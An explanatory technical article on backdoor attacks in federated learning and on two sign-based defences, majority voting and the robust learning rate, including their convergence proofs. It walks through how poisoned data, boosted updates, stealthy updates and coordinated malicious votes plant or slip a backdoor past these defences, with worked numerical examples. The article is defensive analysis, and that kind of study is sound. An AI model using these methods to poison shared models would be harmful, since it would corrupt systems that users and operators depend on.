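# Robust learning rate and signSGD as defences against backdoors in federated learning

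## Federated training, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. The devices, or clients, train copies of the model on their own data and send a central server only the resulting model changes, which it combines. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for phones and tablets, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to collect in one place.

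Because the server never sees the data, it cannot easily tell an honest client from one that an attacker controls. A few malicious clients can send changes that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can later trigger. Two defences try to prevent this by using the sign of each change, which shows whether a client's training raised or lowered a given model parameter. signSGD with majority vote moves every parameter by a fixed step in the direction that most clients vote for. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) proposed the robust learning rate (RLR), which reverses the server's step on parameters where the clients' signs agree too little. Both defences can work only if malicious changes differ from honest ones in a way that is visible in their signs.

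### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the model's current parameters as a vector, $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, trains for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples and ends with parameters $w_t^k$. It then returns its update, $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$, a vector with one entry, or coordinate, for each parameter.

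The server now has to turn many updates into one. The standard rule, federated averaging or FedAvg, takes their average, weighted by the amount of data each client holds:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the model moves along the average update. It is separate from the learning rate clients use in their own training. Suppose one client with 300 examples returns +0.2 on some coordinate and another with 100 examples returns −0.2. The average, weighted by number of examples, is +0.1. With $\eta = 1$ the parameter rises by 0.1, with $\eta = 0.5$ it rises by 0.05, and with a negative $\eta$ it falls.

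The weights open a small loophole, since a malicious client can overstate $n_k$. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, therefore gives all clients in a round equal weight. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) describes the same precaution. Dao and colleagues also varied $\eta$ while attacking plain FedAvg. A higher value implanted the backdoor faster but also made the model forget it faster once the attack stopped. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6.

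Deployed systems can have ten million phones or more, of which the server might pick 100 to 1,000 per round, according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). Experiments are much smaller. In one set-up, Ozdayi and colleagues simulated 3,383 clients, corrupted a tenth of them and sampled one per cent each round, so on average about three of some 33 participants were malicious. The number varies by chance from round to round, which matters for any rule that counts votes.

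### Backdoors and other attacks

Ozdayi and colleagues give a simple example of a backdoor. Their model classifies small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The attacker wants it to classify a sandal as a sneaker whenever the picture contains the trigger, a five-by-five-pixel plus sign in the top-left corner, but still classify other sandals correctly. To teach the model this rule, the malicious clients add the plus sign to half of their sandal pictures, relabel those pictures as sneakers and train on the result.

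Some backdoors work without a mark added to the input. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars, or cars with racing stripes, as birds. They also made a word predictor finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. They call these semantic backdoors because the trigger is a feature of the scene or the sentence, so an innocent user can set it off.

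Both types differ from untargeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to ruin the whole model or stop training from converging. An untargeted attack is noticeable because the model's accuracy on ordinary test data (its main-task accuracy) drops or fails to rise. As Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, a backdoor attacker instead needs the shared model to converge and perform well. A defence that guarantees convergence may therefore still let a backdoor through. Bhagoji and colleagues planted targeted errors even when the server replaced averaging with Krum or the coordinate-wise median, two rules meant to withstand arbitrary malicious updates.

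A clean validation set, meaning correctly labelled examples without triggers, does not reveal a backdoor. In the sandal experiment, FedAvg reached a validation accuracy of 93.5% without an attack and 93.4% with one. Accuracy on ordinary sandals was 98.5% in both cases. The backdoor success rate, the share of sandals with a plus sign that the model labelled as sneakers, rose from 1% without the attack to 100% with it. Ozdayi and colleagues could measure that rate because they knew the trigger and could add it to test pictures, but a server under attack does not know the trigger.

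The server can test each client's model separately before combining them. Bhagoji and colleagues considered this check and a comparison of the distances between updates, and found that both would have detected their simplest attack. They then added terms to the attacker's training objective that penalised low validation accuracy and unusual updates, and a refined version escaped detection in almost all rounds. Testing models this way also requires clean data. Dao and colleagues assume that the server holds none, because such data would conflict with the privacy that federated learning is supposed to offer.

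When training uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server receives only the combined update of all clients in the round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server then cannot detect a malicious update or identify who sent it. Both sign-based defences need at least a count of the signs on each coordinate, which a plain sum of updates does not provide. Most research on defences assumes the server can read every update.

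### Poisoned data, boosted updates and clipping

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls a client changes its training examples, as with the plus signs, and lets normal training produce the update. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training procedure or the update itself, and can send the server any vector.

Averaging weakens data poisoning because a few poisoned updates have little effect when averaged with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested data poisoning and model poisoning on a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients. Data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients to reach a backdoor success rate of 50%, while model poisoning needed 8.

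The difference comes from boosting, in which the attacker multiplies an update so that it outweighs the others. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that client 1 is the only malicious client in the round and has already trained a backdoored model $w^*$. It sends

$$\Delta_t^1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_1}$$

When the server puts this into the FedAvg formula, the factor $\beta$ cancels the client's small weight in the average, and the new model is

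$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \neq 1} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Late in training the honest updates are small or largely cancel one another, so the new model is close to $w^*$. With 30 equally weighted clients and $\eta = 1$, the attacker has to multiply its update by 30. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a single such update raised the backdoor success rate to almost 100%, and that the rate then gradually declined.

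Researchers disagree on how likely such a single-round attack is in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats it as less realistic than a slower attack, in which several malicious clients send poisoned updates over many rounds. Boosting is not always necessary. In the sandal experiment, the attacker poisoned only data and achieved a 100% success rate while controlling a tenth of the clients.

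A boosted update has a large norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Sun and colleagues used this fact to build a defence called norm clipping. The server sets a limit $M$ and shrinks any update whose norm exceeds it, dividing the update by $\max(1, \lVert\Delta_t^k\rVert_2 / M)$. The server can also add a little Gaussian noise to the result to blur any remaining malicious contribution.

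The tests of the defence used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine out of ten honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm of each update to 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not suppress it, but adding noise helped. The attacker knew the limit and trained within it. With a limit of 3 and a boost of 30, the attacker's change could have a norm of at most 0.1 before boosting.

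Clipping limits only the length of an update. It divides every coordinate by the same positive number, which doesn't change any of the signs. Clipping and sign-based rules therefore act on different properties of an update, and a server can use both.

### When clients hold different data

How much a malicious update stands out depends on how much honest updates vary. If a researcher assigns training examples to clients at random, the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and each client's loss equals the overall loss in expectation. Real clients' data are rarely i.i.d., because one person's messages or photos are not a representative sample of everyone's. McMahan and colleagues regard non-i.i.d. data as a defining property of the federated setting.

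To get non-i.i.d. data, some experiments use a dataset with a natural division, such as Federated EMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting. Others split an ordinary dataset artificially, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter α makes the clients' shares less similar. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an α of 0.9 and Dao and colleagues used 0.5, so results labelled "non-i.i.d." may come from rather different conditions.

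I.i.d. data make the defender's job easier, because honest updates resemble one another and a malicious one is easier to pick out. Bhagoji and colleagues assumed i.i.d. data to make their own attack harder. With non-i.i.d. data, an honest client may send an unusual update simply because its user is unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that a server which rejects such updates defeats the purpose of federated learning, which is to learn from diverse users. With sign-based rules, the same problem can arise when honest clients with different data vote against each other on a coordinate that no attacker has touched.

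### The assumptions about sign and size

Ozdayi and colleagues state the idea behind RLR as a conjecture. Honest clients push the model towards parameters $w_{hon}$, which minimise the loss on the main task only, while malicious clients push it towards $w_{adv}$, which minimise the loss on the main and backdoor tasks together. They argue that if these points differ, the combined updates of the two groups "will most likely differ in the directions they specify at least for some dimensions". Given a bound on the number of malicious clients, the server could then use the signs of the updates to steer the model away from $w_{adv}$.

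The conjecture needs the words "most likely" because two different destinations can lie in the same direction on every coordinate. If the model is at (0, 0), $w_{hon}$ at (1, 1) and $w_{adv}$ at (1, 3), both groups send positive signs on both coordinates and differ only in how far away their destinations are. The conjecture also does not specify how many coordinates will differ in direction, or whether the backdoor depends on them. A vote can help only on coordinates where the honest clients mostly agree with each other and the malicious clients disagree with them.

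Later defences use similar ideas. The defence in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) compares each update's direction with the overall direction of all updates, and the signs of its most significant entries with the majority's. It then discards updates whose agreement is unusual. According to *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), using both comparisons helps because an attacker can alter the signs and sizes of certain entries without changing the update's overall direction.

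A separate assumption concerns size. Sun and colleagues expect malicious updates to be unusually large, which follows if the attacker boosts them but has no clear basis otherwise. Another version is that malicious updates are concentrated on few coordinates. In Bhagoji and colleagues' simplest attack on Fashion-MNIST, the malicious update was much sparser than an honest one. Its values also covered a smaller range, even though the attacker had boosted it, so a server that looked only for unusually large entries could have missed it. According to the 2026 paper on alignment checking, honest and malicious updates become harder to tell apart by size as the model converges, which is also when a boosted replacement works best.

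Several kinds of evidence bear on these assumptions. Proofs establish when the two rules converge and what sort of malicious client they tolerate. The rules' designers ran experiments in settings they chose, and other researchers have measured the signs and sizes of actual updates. Attacks are also informative, especially adaptive ones, whose designers know the defence and try to make malicious updates look like honest ones. Independent comparisons such as BackFed test the defences against attacks that the defences' designers did not select.

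## How majority voting and the robust learning rate treat an update

Majority voting began as a way to reduce network traffic. When many machines train one large model together, each machine (a worker) computes a gradient from its own share of the examples. Each entry of the gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter, and moving the parameter against the slope lowers the loss. Workers normally send the full gradient to a central server at every step, which can become a bottleneck. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed that workers send only the sign of each entry.

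### Voting to save bandwidth

Suppose $N$ workers train a model with $d$ parameters. Worker $k$ computes its gradient $g_k$ and sends the server $d$ signs. For each coordinate, the server adds up the $N$ signs it has received and returns only the sign of the sum. Every worker then moves every parameter by the same fixed amount $\delta$, against the slope that most workers reported:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \delta\,\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} \operatorname{sgn}(g_k)\Big)$$

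Here $x_t$ is the vector of parameters, and sgn replaces each positive entry of a vector with +1 and each negative entry with −1.

Computers usually store a gradient entry in 32 bits, one for the sign and 31 for the size. Ordinary distributed training with $N$ workers and $d$ parameters therefore uses $64Nd$ bits per step, because each worker sends and receives 32 bits per parameter. Majority voting uses $2Nd$ bits, which is 32 times fewer. Some earlier compression schemes lost part of their saving when the server replied to the workers, because a sum of compressed gradients takes more bits than a single one. With majority voting, the server sends back only the majority sign for each parameter, which takes one bit.

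The saving in time is smaller than the saving in bits. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image classifier on up to 15 cloud machines. Communication was often about four times faster than with a leading library for full-precision training, and the whole run took about 25% less time. The model was slightly less accurate on test data.

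That second paper also presented voting as a protection against faulty machines. One worker can corrupt the entire model by sending an infinite value if the server averages gradients, but it gets only one vote per coordinate, whatever it sends, if the server counts votes. Bernstein and Zhao's team considered random or inverted gradients, which threaten convergence, and did not design the rule against backdoors.

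Because majority voting discards the sizes of gradient entries, it can move a parameter the wrong way even when every worker is honest. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that equals 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, so the true slope is positive, but its sign is negative 90% of the time, and a vote among such workers usually moves the parameter the wrong way. Their convergence proofs exclude this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric and has a single peak. In a federated system, the rare large value could come from a client whose user has unusual data.

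### Voting on federated updates

A federated client differs from a worker in a data centre in that it trains for several steps before it reports anything. The server therefore takes the sign of the whole update, $\Delta_t^k$, and adds the result to the model, since the update already points in the direction the client wants to move. Ozdayi and colleagues call this version sign aggregation:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_t} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_t^k)\Big)$$

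Unlike FedAvg, the formula does not weight clients by how much data they have. Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia (2020), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings*, left such weights out of their own federated version, SignFed, so that malicious clients could not multiply their votes by overstating how much data they hold. As a result, an honest client with ten thousand examples counts no more than one with ten.

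When most votes are close, the treatment of zeros and ties can affect the result. If a client's training leaves a parameter unchanged, the ordinary sign function returns 0 and the client abstains. SignFed clients instead pick +1 or −1 at random, which keeps the message to one bit but adds a meaningless vote. *SignSGD with Federated Voting* (2024) defines the server's output as either −1 or +1, so the server needs a way to break ties when the number of voters is even.

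Kerkouche and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. SignFed's accuracy was very similar to that of standard federated averaging on three image datasets and one of film reviews. The 32-fold reduction in data they report applies only to what clients send to the server. A phone that the server picks for the first time still has to download the whole model. Workers in a data centre keep a copy of the model, so they need only the latest signs.

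The fixed step was 0.001, so a parameter could move by at most 0.001 per round, or 0.1 over the 100 rounds used for most of the datasets. This caps how far an attacker can push any parameter.

The same fixed step also gives close votes more influence than they have under FedAvg. Say that 17 clients return +0.0001 on some coordinate and 16 return −0.0001. Their average is about +0.000003, so FedAvg with $\eta = 1$ would barely move the parameter. Majority voting moves it by the full 0.001, as if all 33 clients had agreed. If one client in the majority changes its vote, the parameter moves by 0.001 in the opposite direction. An attacker with a few votes thus has the greatest effect on coordinates where the signs of the benign (honest) clients are split almost evenly.

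### Reversing the step where clients disagree

The robust learning rate addresses exactly these coordinates. Ozdayi and colleagues built it as an extension of majority voting, but they use the signs only to choose the direction of the server's step. On each coordinate $i$, the server computes the vote margin $v_i$, which is the absolute value of the sum of the clients' signs, and compares it with a learning threshold $\theta$:

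$$v_i = \Big|\sum_{k \in S_t} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{t,i}^k)\Big|, \qquad \eta_{\theta,i} = \begin{cases} +\eta & \text{when } v_i \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{when } v_i < \theta \end{cases}$$

If 25 of 33 clients send a positive value for a parameter and 8 send a negative one, the margin is 17. This is above the threshold $\theta = 7$, so the server takes the normal step. If the split is 18 to 15, the margin is 3, which is below the threshold, so the server takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction.

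The paper's text leaves out the equation's absolute value and has the server reverse its step wherever "the sum of signs of updates is less than θ". Read literally, that would reverse the step even when all 33 clients vote to lower a parameter, because their signs add up to −33. Clients could then never lower a parameter by agreeing to do so. The equation must be the intended rule, since it treats agreement in both directions alike.

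Ozdayi and colleagues reverse the step on disputed coordinates because they want the server to increase the attacker's loss. Setting the step to zero would be more cautious, but it would only stop the model from moving along those coordinates. To show how reversal could increase the loss, they consider clients that take a single gradient step on all their data, so that each update equals the negative of the client's gradient. Adding the average update lowers the average loss, so subtracting it raises the loss. If the malicious clients determine the average's direction on a disputed coordinate, subtracting it moves the model away from the backdoor.

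However, the server cannot determine who is responsible. If the average gradient on a coordinate is $g$, a normal step changes the average loss by roughly $-\eta g^2$ and a reversed step by $+\eta g^2$. When benign clients' gradients cancel, $g$ is close to zero and reversal raises the loss very little. But the values may not cancel even when the signs are evenly split, and a low margin can also occur without disagreement. In a word-prediction model, for example, some parameters belong to a single word, and a client whose user never types that word may leave them unchanged and send zeros. If only two of 33 clients use the word and the rest send zeros, the margin is at most 2, and with $\theta = 7$ the server moves those parameters away from what both clients have learned.

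Reversal can end on its own. Suppose that benign clients' votes on a parameter are split because it is already near its best value. Reversed steps can push it away from that value until enough clients vote to bring it back. The margin then passes the threshold and the normal step returns. This could make training slower and noisier without stopping it.

RLR can sit on top of any aggregation rule. If $g(\{\Delta_t\})$ now stands for the combined update that some rule produces, the server computes

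$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_\theta \odot g(\{\Delta_t\})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The combined update can be the FedAvg average, an average of clipped updates with added noise, the coordinate-wise median or the result of a majority vote. In the first three cases, clients have to send full values, so the 32-fold saving disappears. With majority voting underneath, one bit per coordinate is still enough, because both the vote and the margin depend only on signs.

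### What the threshold means

With $\theta = 0$, every coordinate passes and RLR has no effect. If $\theta$ exceeds the number of clients in the round, no coordinate can pass, so the server reverses the whole update, which would drive the model steadily away from what its clients have learned.

Ozdayi and colleagues recommend a threshold $\theta$ between $KF + 1$ and $K - KF$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $F$ the malicious share. $K$ has to mean the clients who take part in a round. With a malicious share of a tenth, counting all 3,383 clients in the non-i.i.d. experiment would put the lower end at about 339, but only about 33 clients vote. For 33 voters, the range is about 4 to 30. They used $\theta = 4$ in their i.i.d. experiments and $\theta = 7$ in their non-i.i.d. ones, so 7 is near the bottom of that range.

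With $m$ malicious clients in the round, the lower end of the threshold's range is $m + 1$. The attacker then cannot reach the threshold when all other clients abstain or their votes cancel out exactly, but it can still reach it if the benign votes lean slightly its way.

The upper end equals the number of benign clients, which is too high. With 30 benign and 3 malicious clients, it allows $\theta = 30$. If all benign clients vote plus and the malicious ones vote minus, the margin is 27, which is below $\theta$, so the server reverses a unanimous benign decision. To prevent this, $\theta$ must not exceed the number of benign clients minus the number of malicious ones, here 27.

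The same effect appears at lower thresholds. Suppose the 30 benign clients split 19 to 11. Their margin of 8 passes $\theta = 7$ if the malicious clients abstain. If all three malicious clients vote with the minority, the split becomes 19 to 14, the margin drops to 5 and the server reverses its step. A few malicious clients can therefore make the server step against the benign majority without winning the vote. A higher threshold gives them more coordinates on which to do this, while a lower one lets through more of the votes that they win narrowly.

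The level of agreement that a given $\theta$ requires also depends on the size of the round. With 33 votes and no abstentions, a margin of 7 requires a split of at least 20 to 13, or 61% agreement. With ten votes, a margin of 4 requires 7 to 3, or 70%. Because the margin of 33 votes is always odd, a threshold of 6 has the same effect in that round as a threshold of 7.

### Three malicious votes on a near-tied coordinate

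A small calculation shows how the rules compare when benign clients have no common preference. The example does not come from any of the papers, although its numbers resemble the non-i.i.d. set-up of Ozdayi and colleagues. Of the 33 clients in the round, three are malicious and always vote plus. Each of the 30 benign clients independently votes plus or minus with equal probability, and no client abstains. The threshold is 7.

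Let $X$ be the number of benign clients that happen to vote with the bloc. The other $30 - X$ vote against it, so the sum of all signs is

$$S = 3 + X - (30 - X) = 2X - 27$$

There are $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824, equally likely patterns of benign votes, and $\binom{30}{j}$ of them have exactly $j$ votes for the bloc. Hence

$$P(X = j) = \binom{30}{j} \Big/ 2^{30}$$

For example, $X = 14$ has a probability of 145,422,675 / 1,073,741,824, or about 13.5%. The outcome depends only on whether $S$ is positive and whether $|S| \ge 7$, so the values of $X$ fall into four ranges. There are 53,009,102 patterns with $X \le 10$, 260,880,375 with $X$ from 11 to 13, 445,962,870 with $X$ from 14 to 16, and 313,889,477 with $X \ge 17$.

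| Benign votes for the bloc ($X$) | Sum of signs ($S$) | Probability | Majority vote | RLR on FedAvg, if the bloc dominates the average | RLR on sign aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −27 to −7 | 4.9% | away from the bloc | with the bloc | away |
| 11 to 13 | −5 to −1 | 24.3% | away | away | with the bloc |
| 14 to 16 | +1 to +5 | 41.5% | with the bloc | away | away |
| 17 to 30 | +7 to +33 | 29.2% | with the bloc | with the bloc | with the bloc |

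Under majority voting, the model moves in the bloc's direction whenever $S$ is positive, which happens on 41.5% + 29.2%, or about 71%, of such coordinates. Three clients out of 33 can raise the chance from 50% to about 71% because the sum of the other 30 clients' random signs has a standard deviation of only about 5.5, so three extra votes often decide the result.

For RLR on FedAvg, the sizes of the values matter as well as the signs. If the bloc's values dominate the average, the average is always positive and plain FedAvg always follows the bloc. This is certain when each malicious value is more than ten times as large as the largest benign one, because three such values outweigh 30 benign ones even if all 30 are negative. In that case, a server using RLR keeps its step only when the margin is at least 7 (the first and last rows of the table), so the model moves in the bloc's direction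 on 4.9% + 29.2%, or about 34%, of the coordinates and away from it on about 66%.

With RLR on sign aggregation, the server moves with the majority when the margin is large and against it when the margin is small. This reversal works against the attacker when the bloc wins narrowly, as in the third row, but helps the attacker when a narrow benign majority outvotes the bloc, as in the second row. The model moves the bloc's way on 24.3% + 29.2%, or 53.5%, of the coordinates. That is well below 71%, but still gives the attacker slightly better than even odds.

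These percentages can also apply to averages and medians. If all 33 clients send values of equal size and have equal weight, the FedAvg average has the same sign as the majority, so RLR on FedAvg also moves the bloc's way 53.5% of the time. So does RLR on the coordinate-wise median, because the median of 33 nonzero values has the sign that most of them share. RLR therefore does best on near-tied coordinates when the attacker sends conspicuously large values, and loses much of its advantage when malicious values look like benign ones.

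Small differences in probability can add up over many rounds. If benign votes stayed random throughout, 100 rounds of majority voting with a step of 0.001 would shift a parameter by an average of 0.042 in the bloc's direction, compared with 0.007 for RLR on sign aggregation. Benign clients will begin to vote against the shift if it harms the main task, but they have no reason to do so if the parameter hardly matters to them.

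The number of malicious clients also varies between rounds. If a tenth of a large population is malicious, a random sample of 33 clients contains six or more of them in about 11% of rounds. A bloc of six wins a majority vote on 88% of near-tied coordinates. With $\theta = 7$, the model moves in the bloc's direction on 51% of these coordinates under RLR on FedAvg, if the bloc again dominates the average, and on 61% under RLR on sign aggregation. Ozdayi and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 7 for six malicious clients, so a threshold within the recommended range can still let the bloc set the direction of about half of the near-tied coordinates.

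Everything so far assumes that benign votes are random, so each honest worker sends the correct sign with probability one half. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analyse the more general case in which this probability is $p$. The share of attackers that their convergence proof tolerates falls to zero as $p$ approaches one half.

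With $p = 0.8$ and the bloc voting for the wrong sign, the 30 benign clients now cast 24 correct votes on average, and the bloc wins a majority vote on only about one coordinate in a thousand. RLR on sign aggregation does a little worse, because the server reverses its step on some coordinates that the benign clients win narrowly, and the model moves in the bloc's direction on about 2.5% of the coordinates. RLR on FedAvg becomes almost useless if the bloc still dominates the average, because the margin reaches 7 on 97% of the coordinates, and there the server keeps a step that follows the bloc.

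### One very large value

A case with ten clients makes the problem plain. Nine benign clients return +0.01 on some coordinate, and one malicious client returns −1. The sum of the signs is $9 - 1 = 8$, which comfortably passes a threshold of 4, so RLR keeps the normal step. But with equal weights the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.01 - 1}{10} = -0.091$$

and the model follows the attacker, against the votes of nine clients out of ten. Without the attacker, the average would have been +0.01. RLR checks whether the clients agree with each other. It does not check whether the average points in the direction they agreed on.

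Majority voting avoids this problem because the server discards the size of each value before combining them. The malicious −1 becomes one negative vote, as would −1,000,000, and the parameter rises by the fixed step. Mengoli and colleagues call this a filtering effect, which lets attackers manipulate only the number of wrong signs. Clipping would change nothing here because it preserves signs. RLR on sign aggregation is protected in the same way, and so is RLR on the coordinate-wise median in this example, since the median of the ten values is +0.01.

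RLR on FedAvg needs a separate limit on the size of updates, and norm clipping is the obvious candidate. Ozdayi and colleagues assume a clipping bound in their convergence theorem. The vote margins are the same whether the server counts the votes before or after clipping.

Clipping only partly solves the problem, because it limits the norm of the whole update and not the size of each entry. An update with −1 on one coordinate and small values elsewhere may have a norm of little more than 1, so the limit of 3 that worked for Sun and colleagues would leave it unchanged. Clipping does restrict the number of coordinates on which an attacker can overrule everyone else.

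For the model that both teams used, which has about 1.2 million parameters, we can roughly estimate how many coordinates one malicious client can outweigh under clipping. If each of nine benign clients sends an update with a norm of 2, spread evenly over all coordinates, each entry has a size of $2/\sqrt{1{,}200{,}000}$, or about 0.0018. To outweigh nine benign entries with the same sign, the malicious client needs an opposing value above 0.0164. If clipping limits its norm to 3, it can send such values on at most about 33,000 coordinates, or just under 3% of the model. Without clipping, it could do so on all 1.2 million. Real updates are less even, so the true number could be quite different. Whether 3% of the coordinates is enough for a backdoor depends on which ones the attacker chooses.

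The figure of 34% for RLR on FedAvg assumed that the bloc's values dominate the average, which clipping makes harder. As clipping shrinks the malicious values towards the size of the benign ones, the model moves a shorter distance, but the share of near-tied coordinates on which it moves the bloc's way rises towards 53.5%.

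## What the proofs establish

Researchers have proved convergence theorems for both rules. The theorems bound the average size of the gradient during training, because training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best possible parameters. If the bound shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, the model approaches a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction.

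### How often an honest sign is wrong

The analysis of majority voting starts with a single honest client that computes a gradient from a random batch of its examples. Each entry equals the true slope $g_i$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The signal-to-noise ratio $r_i = |g_i|/\sigma_i$ compares the two. Bernstein and colleagues assume that the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around zero, and they prove that

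$$P(\text{wrong sign on } i) \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9\,r_i^2} & \text{if } r_i > 2/\sqrt{3} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{2} - \dfrac{r_i}{2\sqrt{3}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof uses Gauss's 1823 inequality, which limits how often a random variable with a single-peaked distribution falls far from the peak. Because the distribution is also symmetric, only half of the large deviations go in the wrong direction, which halves the limit. An honest participant therefore sends the wrong sign with probability at most one half, however weak the signal.

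The bound can fail without the assumption. In the earlier example, a gradient entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.27. For that ratio, the formula gives a probability of at most 42% for a wrong sign, but the actual probability is 90%.

To support the assumption, Bernstein and colleagues plotted the gradient noise of three randomly chosen parameters early in training, and all three distributions were close to symmetric with one peak. Three parameters are a small sample, but one would also expect this shape in general because averages over a batch of examples tend towards a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

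Bernstein and colleagues also tracked the signal-to-noise ratio of every parameter while they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on small colour photographs in batches of 128. By about the fortieth pass over the data, every ratio had fallen below $2/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.15, and stayed there for the rest of training. They used this finding to simplify their convergence bound. Low ratios are a disadvantage in a defence against backdoors, because honest signs become less reliable as the ratio falls, which gives a few malicious votes more influence. Federated clients take several training steps before they report, so the ratios of their updates may differ from these.

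### Attackers who choose blindly

The attacker in Bernstein and colleagues' proof is a "blind multiplicative adversary". It computes an honest gradient and multiplies each entry by a number that it must choose before it sees the gradient. It can therefore rescale its gradient, randomise the signs or invert them. Rescaling by a positive number has no effect on a vote, and the proof shows that inverting every sign does the most harm.

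Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of $N$ clients inverts its signs and that an honest sign is correct with probability $p$. The server then receives $N/2 + (1-2\alpha)N(p - \tfrac12)$ correct votes on average, which is more than half whenever $\alpha$ is below one half and $p$ is above it. A standard inequality about deviations from an average turns this lead into a bound:

$$P(\text{vote wrong on } i) \le \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt{N}\,r_i}$$

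Over $T$ rounds, the average gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\lVert g_t\rVert_1 \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{T}}\left[\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\,\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert_1}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\lVert L\rVert_1 (f_0 - f^*)}\right]$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, $L$ describes how sharply the loss curves along each coordinate, $f_0$ is the initial loss, and $f^*$ is a lower bound on the loss.

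In the theorem, the attackers' only effect is to multiply the noise by $1/(1-2\alpha)$. This factor is 1.25 when 10% of the clients are malicious, 5 at 40% and 10 at 45%. More clients can make up for it, but offsetting a factor of 5 requires 25 times as many because the noise shrinks with the square root of $N$. In an experiment consistent with the theorem, an image classifier trained on seven machines still learned when three of them inverted their signs, although training became slightly unstable until Bernstein and colleagues lowered the learning rate.

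The theorem requires each client's batch to contain as many examples as there are rounds, so a run of 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 examples per client in every round. A phone with a few hundred photos cannot provide them. Bernstein and colleagues also proved convergence with one example per step, but only for a single machine without attackers.

A backdoor attacker does not fit the definition of a blind adversary, because it trains on poisoned images and sends the resulting signs, which no multiplier chosen in advance would produce. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who could see their gradients and cooperate might control the vote.

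### Attackers who know the true gradient

Mengoli and colleagues remove the blindness. Their attackers know the true gradient, see what every honest client sends and coordinate their votes. The most they can do to slow training is to vote against the true sign on every coordinate. The server then gets correct votes only from honest clients, $(1-\alpha)Np$ of them on average. For these to form a majority, $(1-\alpha)p$ must exceed one half, or

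$$\alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If honest clients are always right, the limit is one half, as in the blind case. If they are right with probability $p = 0.6$, the limit is about 17%, and with $p = 0.52$ it is about 4%.

The blind case has no such dependence on $p$ because a blind attacker only inverts its own noisy sign. When honest signs are almost random, inverted ones are almost random too and do little harm. An informed attacker always votes for the wrong sign. With 30 honest clients, three attackers and $p = 0.52$, the correct sign leads on average by about 1.1 votes if the attackers are blind, but the wrong sign leads on average by 1.8 if they are informed.

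The signal-to-noise ratio determines $p$. The table shows this relationship for Gaussian noise and, for comparison, the general bound of Bernstein and colleagues. The last column applies the limit of Mengoli and colleagues to the Gaussian figures.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong signs, general bound | Wrong signs, Gaussian noise | Limit on malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.3% | 48.8% |
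| 1.15 | 16.7% | 12.4% | 42.9% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.05 | 48.6% | 48.0% | 3.8% |

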